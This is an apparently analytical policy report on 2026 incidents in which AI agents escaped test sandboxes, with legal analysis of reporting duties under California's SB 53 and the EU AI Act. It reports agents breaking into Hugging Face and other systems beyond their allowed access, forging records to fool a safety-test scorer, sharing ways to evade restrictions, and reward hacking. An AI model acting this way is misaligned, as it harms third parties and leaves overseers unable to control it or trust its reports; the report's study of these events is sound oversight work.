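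The sceptical reading is that people ran dangerous tests carelessly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that the places where developers deliberately remove frontier models' restraints are less controlled than people assumed, and that the models are not generally escaping. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. On this view the models were trying too hard to do what someone had asked. Anthropic reached a partly similar view of its own incidents, finding serious misalignment but no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

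The sceptics are largely right about the breaches in Irregular's environment, although the models could have stopped and mostly did not. Their case is weaker for the Hugging Face breach, where hundreds of agents coordinated, broke through a boundary that was supposed to hold and tried to falsify their records. Cotra's argument is weakest where it moves from cheating on a test to seeking lasting control of a company. The July agents worked to pass the test, and many also worked to help the group, but there is no good evidence that they had goals extending beyond the test.

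Some experimental evidence supports her narrower claim that better containment does not address the cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons when doing so seemed likely to satisfy a grader. None of the production models Anthropic tested in the hacking simulations behaved as badly. Another language model simulated every response from the outside world, so the result may not transfer to real systems. But it suggests that training which rewards cheating can produce the persistence seen in July. Both companies have named their training environments as a source of the problem (Fortune, 2026).

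### Insiders, stolen weights and sabotaged research

Some of the main worries about internal use did not arise in these breaches. No employee set out to do harm, no published account describes model weights leaving a developer, and no model is known to have corrupted a safety study.

Transformer describes how a malicious insider could persuade a well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government, or could remove the model's filters and have it run a large cyberattack. The Hugging Face breach shows that such a person would have a powerful tool, but it is no evidence of how many employees might want to do this or how easily a company would catch them.

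Anthropic was worried about attacks from outside well before July. In early April it concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

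The closest known case of outsiders reaching such a model involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced the limited release (Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026)). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The Next Web adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

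Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* also describes the investigation as continuing. No outcome appears to have been published, so this remains a well-supported press report and not a confirmed breach. There appears to be no confirmed case of outsiders reaching an unreleased or restricted model. Even if Bloomberg's account is fully accurate, the group could use the model but did not have its weights, and Anthropic could in principle cut off the group's access.

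Sabotage of research is the hardest of these risks to observe. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic defines the threat as a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes later harm more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. A model could do this by changing a few numbers or steering researchers towards a dead end. Because the researchers don't know the right answer in advance, they might never notice.

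The July agents came closest to this when they tried to fool the scorer of a safety test. If they had succeeded undetected, OpenAI would have had a false picture of what its models could do. The agents were apparently trying to get a good score, not to mislead OpenAI's research, but the damage to the research could be the same. In 2025, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", according to a review by METR. By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was reporting more uncertainty because of the recent incidents.

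Models will have more opportunities for sabotage as they do more of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### What developers changed

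OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. It now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. Its new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which may have reached the company's critical level of hacking ability, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial expense that a competitor could avoid by not monitoring.

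Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its pre-release models and briefly paused its internal tests. It also stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The new monitors can block an action before it takes effect, and Anthropic reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents.

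Organisations that test Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow similar rules. They should seal the test off from the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the model can solve the task, tell it which systems are off limits and watch it in real time.

Some of Anthropic's changes began before the breaches came to light. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze its training environments for about a month to repair them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. The summer's response therefore looks less sudden, but a serious effort to fix training and security did not prevent the later breaches. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed real warnings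 about faulty training environments as false alarms.

### Who has checked the changes

Developers are giving more outsiders access than they did before the summer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

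OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible choices but says the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and does not mention Altman's promise.

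Little of the work published so far tests the new safeguards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its November assessment, but that assessment concerned the speed of AI research. The outside investigation at OpenAI covered what the agents did in July, not what the company built afterwards. METR's inquiry into Anthropic's breaches is separate from these, and AISI also intends to have METR review its incident.

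According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation would need the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper work, METR would also like to remove parts of the training data and see what changes. The investigators at OpenAI could not question the model behind most of the attack. Until someone outside the companies can do these things and publish the results, the claims that the new monitors work and the new training is safer rest mainly on the developers' own tests.

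## California's SB 53 applied to the breaches

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first law in the United States to make frontier AI developers report certain safety incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force for all the known breaches. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). State officials and press reports have concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. That conclusion is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident that the law lists, but doubtful for the fourth, which concerns models that deceive their own developer.

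### Who must report

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones have to publish a safety framework, and only they face penalties.

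None of these definitions depends on a model's release. A snapshot or a research prototype is a frontier model if its training took enough computing power, so SB 53 can apply before release, unlike laws that apply only once a product reaches the market.

The computing threshold could still exclude some of the models involved. OpenAI describes its internal-only model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that both models are on the same side of the threshold but doesn't show which side. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of a joint hearing on 10 August, records Kyla Guru of Anthropic saying that one model in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. She asked whether the threshold should be lower. She may have been using "frontier" loosely, but if the model was below the threshold, the law only encouraged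 Anthropic to report.

### What counts as an incident

The incident definition relies on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

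The risk must also arise from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

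A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

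Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet hurt anyone or caused enormous losses.

### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can amend its report later.

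The report gives the date, a short, plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so Hugging Face could have reported the July breach itself. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

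SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. A developer could meet every deadline in the law while the victim remained unaware of the break-in, as Services Australia was for almost three months.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

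A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. This is a small sum for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A frontier developer below that threshold has the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't.

### Where internal use comes in

Separately from incident reports, SB 53 requires a large developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to Cal OES in writing. They are confidential, and Cal OES must limit access to staff who need the information.

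These summaries matter because SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count. SB 53 would therefore never require a transparency report for the internal-only model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

But the summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports. Cal OES might not learn of a breach early in one quarter until the next, and then only if the developer discussed it in its assessment of catastrophic risk.

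The safety framework that each large developer must publish also has to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report.

This could matter for OpenAI, because Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If OpenAI promised controls in its framework but staff did not apply them, he could sue without proving that the breach was a critical safety incident. But SB 53 does not set standards for the content of these frameworks, so such a case would depend on how specific OpenAI's promises were.

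### The Hugging Face breach and the harm requirements

The clause on model weights does not fit the breach, because no published account describes the agents reaching the weights of a frontier model, and nobody was hurt.

The catastrophic-risk clause comes closer to applying, because the agents did two things the definition lists. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control for days. But the highest published estimate of OpenAI's computing costs for the investigation is $15 million, or 1.5% of the $1 billion damage threshold. Hugging Face also had costs, and stolen data may count as lost property, but nothing published suggests losses near $1 billion.

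SB 53 does not define loss of control, but its loss-of-control clause requires death or bodily injury, so the breach falls outside the clause however the term is defined.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Much of the public discussion has overlooked the deception clause. The clause does not require any injury, and its exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of this kind. The exception does not apply to the other three clauses, so a developer would have to report a death caused by an agent in a hacking test. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* incorrectly reported that SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

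The California Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), gave legislators a similarly incomplete summary. It describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

At that hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published detailed accounts of how the agents had tried to manipulate records. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the deception.

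The evidence that the agents used deceptive techniques is fairly strong, since Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in dozens of transcripts. But almost all of the forgeries were meant for an automated scorer that OpenAI was not running.

The clause covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring. OpenAI could argue that a model cannot subvert monitoring that does not exist, though "to subvert" more naturally describes an aim than a result. It is less clear whether a test scorer is part of a developer's monitoring or only grades the test. The scorer the agents had in mind would have checked whether they had broken the rules, which makes it look more like monitoring.

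Some of the agents' other conduct fits the clause less well. Exploiting an unknown flaw to leave the sandbox defeated one of OpenAI's controls but was closer to a break-in than a deception. The agent that described a malicious code change as harmless diagnostics was deceiving Hugging Face's staff, but the clause covers only deception of the developer.

The exception for evaluations probably does not apply. It covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI's best reply would be that a hacking test is designed to elicit attacks on any defences the model meets, including the developer's own. This stretches the wording, especially as the instructions allowed agents to use only the flaw named in the task.

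The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide whether it showed a materially higher chance of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. The case for reporting is that about 700 agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, and that a developer with unreliable records may not notice the next one in time.

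On the other side, the known forgeries were only small trials, and the agents were trying to pass a test. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the August hearing, attributed the breach to three conditions that he said are not representative of normal deployment. SB 53 also gives no baseline for "increased", so the comparison could be with earlier models or with the developer's last risk assessment.

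The law's general provisions can support either reading. One requires courts to construe SB 53 liberally to carry out its purposes, and a legislative finding calls timely incident reports essential for informing the authorities about emerging risks. But another finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which suggests legislators were not mainly thinking about tests.

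OpenAI therefore arguably had a duty to report. Cal OES's position is defensible if the office concluded that the deception did not demonstrate enough catastrophic risk. It is weak if the office relied on the lack of injuries or on the agents being in a test. The remarks that Mission Local quotes don't include the office's reason.

A developer has to make this judgement quickly. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. On 10 August, Lindsay told legislators that he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" while the investigation continued. SB 53 allows a developer to correct an early report but gives no extra time to decide whether to file one.

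### The other breaches

SB 53 almost certainly did not cover the other breaches. None of them is known to have injured anyone or caused losses anywhere near $1 billion, so only the clause on deceiving the developer could apply. Anthropic found no attempts by its models to evade oversight. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 deceived people outside Anthropic. The model that broke into the Medicare statistics portal is not known to have deceived OpenAI.

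The German wiki is the closest of these cases, because OpenAI's agents used it to exchange ways to get around the company's restrictions and hide their activity. That could count as deception aimed at OpenAI's controls. But the known harm was small, and it would be hard to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

### How the final amendments narrowed the law

An earlier version of SB 53 defined incidents more broadly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes made after the committee first approved the bill. One change narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". Another removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and required the confidential summaries instead.

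The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits due to begin in 2030. They also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and the committee's staff pointed out that this left outside testers and auditors unprotected. Much of the 2026 testing took place in an environment built by an outside company, so the unprotected workers probably include some of the people best placed to notice a breach.

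SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that this excludes most people who work at AI companies. But the rules define an incident slightly more broadly than the duty to report to Cal OES does, and include unauthorised access to model weights that damages property, even when nobody is hurt. A developer would not have to report such access to Cal OES unless another clause applied.

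According to the committee's analysis, the changes were made to address the opposition's concerns. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others. He described the concerns about large developers as in good faith, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. These accounts are compatible, since companies can lobby for changes that there are also good reasons to make.

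Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it as "very light touch". He cited the confidential reports on unreleased models as one of the protections that would keep the law from undermining innovation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected, calling the quarterly summaries unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them. They also argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days.

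Security is a good reason to keep internal assessments confidential, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. It does not justify a narrower definition of an incident, since incident reports are confidential too. A better argument for the narrower definition is that Cal OES would struggle to review every minor failure at every developer, but requiring death or injury also excludes serious ones, such as an intrusion into 41 of another company's production machines.

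### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, citing "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

He may be right, but he did not name the provisions he had in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the vetoed bill offers some support. The bill would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to have safeguards in place before training a frontier model, including the ability to shut the whole system down. It also provided for penalties when a model caused theft or damage to property, or an imminent risk to public safety, and the description mentions no $1 billion threshold for those penalties. The agents' theft of credentials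 and private code might have qualified.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement is directly relevant to OpenAI's slow search in July for running copies of models in the internal-only model's family. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the breach, because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, and a legal duty to have safeguards would not have guaranteed that anyone responded correctly.

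Newsom argued in his message vetoing SB 1047 that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that regulation should follow evidence about what AI systems can do. The breaches have since provided some of that evidence. His office now points out that he signed SB 53 and says it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who urged the veto, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna thinks federal regulation would be better.

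### Doubts about compliance and OpenAI's proposed amendments

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She may have meant the computing threshold, as Guru seems to have understood her, or the level of harm that makes an incident reportable. She also complained that the law leaves "gaping holes", because a very significant cyberattack might still cause less than $1 billion in damage.

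Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer complied, because the incident reports and internal-use summaries are both confidential. Cal OES can see whether a developer has sent the summaries, but it may not know about an incident the developer decided not to report.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, in a request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models cannot get round a developer's internal controls.

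This description would fit the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches well. The word "could" might also cover cases where a model got into a system but took nothing, as Google says of its own incidents. But in the passage it published, OpenAI asks for monitoring and doesn't mention a wider duty to report. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a similar breach and still have no duty to tell Cal OES.

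OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. For that reason, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, found OpenAI's claim to support the law "a little funny". But he welcomed the specific request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He is probably right that the request carries extra weight coming from OpenAI, whose own test showed the problem.

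Removing the harm requirement would not help much if the deadline stayed the same. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw agents getting into the company's internal network. If that had been reportable, the company would have had until 12 July to report it, one day after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's production machines.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and it is unclear whether any legislator introduced the changes before the session ended. California enacted another AI law, SB 813, on 9 September. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the law adds a chapter to the Government Code, whereas SB 53's reporting rules are in the Business and Professions Code.

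SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the legislature would have to take up on its own.

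## The EU AI Act applied to models that were never released

The Hugging Face breach fits the definition of a reportable incident in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, more easily than the one in SB 53, because the Act's definition does not require a death, an injury or $1 billion in damage. A code of practice that OpenAI signed also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events that developers should report, and sets a deadline of five days. It is harder to show that the Act applies to the model. Many of the Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. OpenAI never did this with the internal-only model behind most of the attack.

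### The duty, the exclusions and the fines

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay", relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

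Only providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" have this duty. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act may cover models that SB 53 does not. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training is complete.

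Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is "serious" if it causes, directly or indirectly, one of four kinds of harm, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a violation of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

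DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have widely criticised.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development activity before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

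*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to simplify how it is carried out. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, so the original 2024 text applied during the attack.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For any company with a turnover above €500 million, 3% is the higher amount.

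Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's known breaches all happened before then. A company could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct that predates its power to impose fines. That defence would be weaker against a failure that continued after 2 August 2026, such as a missing follow-up report or an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected.

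Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He argues that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance might hurt more than a single fine.

### What the Code of Practice and the guidelines add

The phrase "without undue delay" does not specify a number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI that covers the most capable models, sets specific deadlines in Commitment 9. The table applies them to the Hugging Face breach.

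| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No sign of this |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days | Fits |
| Death of a person | 10 days | None |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Arguable |

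Each period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspicion that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm is enough, even without proof.

The first report should cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company notes anything it does not yet know. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. This schedule gives a company little reason to wait until it has finished its own investigation before telling anyone, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. A company may also combine similar incidents in one report, so Anthropic could have covered its three July disclosures together.

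A reporting deadline that runs from discovery favours companies that do not look for incidents. Commitment 9 partly addresses this by having signatories promise to search media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to tell outsiders how to report them. Article 55 itself requires providers to keep track of incidents, so a provider that never looks is failing in that duty. But the Code also refers signatories to its methods for post-market monitoring, which it defines as starting only once a model is on the market. The commitment is therefore weakest before that point, when most of the 2026 breaches happened.

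Commitment 9, like SB 53, does not require a company to tell a system's owner that its model entered the system. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection, may require some notices.

The Code is voluntary. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes it as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards exist. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. OpenAI has signed all of it, according to The Next Web. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in July 2025. The Commission asks non-signatories to explain how else they intend to comply with the Act. They still have to report serious incidents, but not within a fixed number of days.

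The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In the passage most important for unreleased models, the Commission considers a model's "lifecycle" to begin at the start of the large pre-training run.

A third document with a similar name, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), covers a different duty, incident reporting by providers of high-risk AI systems. Systems are classed as high-risk based on what they are for, such as screening job applicants. A test agent at OpenAI is not high-risk in that sense, however dangerous it may be.

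### Whether the breach was a serious incident

Two of the four harms in Article 3(49) are easy to rule out for the Hugging Face breach. Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm to their health. Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, the company locked the agents out, and no published account describes an irreversible disruption.

The clause on fundamental rights is more likely to apply, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The agents downloaded a private file from a user's account and copied some private data into public repositories. If any of this data identified people, the incident may have led to an infringement of data protection law. However, the file contained material from a hacking test, and no published account shows that the agents exposed personal data from the EU. The Commission would also have to name the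 obligation that someone infringed, and most data protection duties fall on the organisation that holds the data.

One could also argue that the breach caused serious harm to property. The agents ran code on 41 production machines and took private code and credentials, and Hugging Face then had to investigate the breach and replace the credentials. But copying data leaves the owner with the original, and the Act does not specify whether copying counts as harm to property or how much harm is serious.

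Another difficulty is that Article 3(49) refers to an AI system, while Article 55 regulates models. This probably matters little here, since an agent is a model combined with software and tools, which makes it a system in the ordinary sense. The Code avoids the difficulty because its only test is whether the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to the event.

The answer looks simpler under the Code of Practice. The agents carried out a cyberattack and gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The Code doesn't define a "serious" cybersecurity breach, but this would very likely count as one.

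OpenAI could still argue that a cyberattack is a serious incident only if it also leads to one of the four harms in the Act, and that the Code merely sets a faster deadline for reporting such attacks. It could cite the Code's glossary, under which a definition in Article 3 of the Act prevails over any competing interpretation. The argument has some basis, because a voluntary code cannot widen the law. But the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately from harm to property, and the Commission approved it in that form. A signatory that relied on this argument to avoid reporting an attack would be taking a considerable risk.

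The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. I think they are probably right about the breach. The evidence of harm under the Act is incomplete, but OpenAI had promised to report this kind of event, and the Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" allows a loose connection between the agents and the harm.

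The same rules might also have required an earlier report, about the intrusion into OpenAI's own network that its responders saw on 27 June. The Code's entry for cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of a model's weights, so it evidently covers attacks on the developer as well as on outsiders. If the June intrusion was serious enough, the five-day reporting period would have ended on 2 July, almost a week before the July intrusion began.

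The June intrusion probably did not qualify as a serious incident, because it had not led to any of the kinds of harm listed in the Act. It better fits the Code's definition of a near miss. Signatories report data on near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident, so the AI Office would have heard about the June intrusion only after the July incident. This is a weakness in the Code, because a report in June would have come when the July incident might still have been prevented.

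### Whether the duty covers a model that never reached the market

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The case for exempting the internal-only model begins with the Act's exclusions. OpenAI was testing a research model that it had not placed on the market. On an ordinary reading of Article 3(63), the model was not a "general-purpose AI model", so it could not be one with systemic risk. The Next Web likewise takes the view that the Article 55 duties apply once a provider has placed a model on the market.

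The definition of a provider also suggests that the Act does not cover OpenAI's prototype. A provider develops a general-purpose model and places it on the Union market under its own name. Placing a model on the market involves supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply its prototype to anyone. The exclusions are understandable, because a law that treated every experiment as a product would burden research that never affects the public.

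By contrast, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that were never released publicly, so companies cannot assume that in-house models are out of scope. She considers the question especially important because AI systems may come to create new versions of themselves, and such work often happens inside the developer.

The Act's text supports several arguments that the duty to report covers incidents involving unreleased models. OpenAI is already a provider because it has placed other models on the market, and Article 55(1)(c) does not expressly limit the duty to incidents involving those models. Article 55(1)(b), on assessing and mitigating systemic risks, expressly includes risks from a model's development. It would be strange to require a company to assess those risks but exempt it from reporting incidents that occur during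 development.

Both sides can cite recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. It exempts a provider's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but then repeats that the definition should not cover models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A recital can help a court interpret an ambiguous article but cannot override a clear one, so recital 97 is unlikely to settle the matter.

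The word "before" in the exclusions also leaves some doubt about whether they cover OpenAI's prototype, which the company never intended to release. One could argue that the exclusions were meant only for products on their way to customers. That reading seems strained to me, because it would leave a company freer to experiment with a model it planned to sell than with one it planned to keep, and a court would hesitate to infer that from a single word.

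A better argument comes from what the European Commission counts as one model. The Commission treats any further development by the provider after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, not as a new model. It also treats a model as the same one throughout its development, market availability and use.

If a company pre-trains a model, sells one version and further trains another for research, the research version counts under the guidelines as part of a model already on the market, even though no customer has used that version. The Commission could use this reasoning to bring OpenAI's internal-only model within Article 55, but only if that model came from the same pre-training run as a product.

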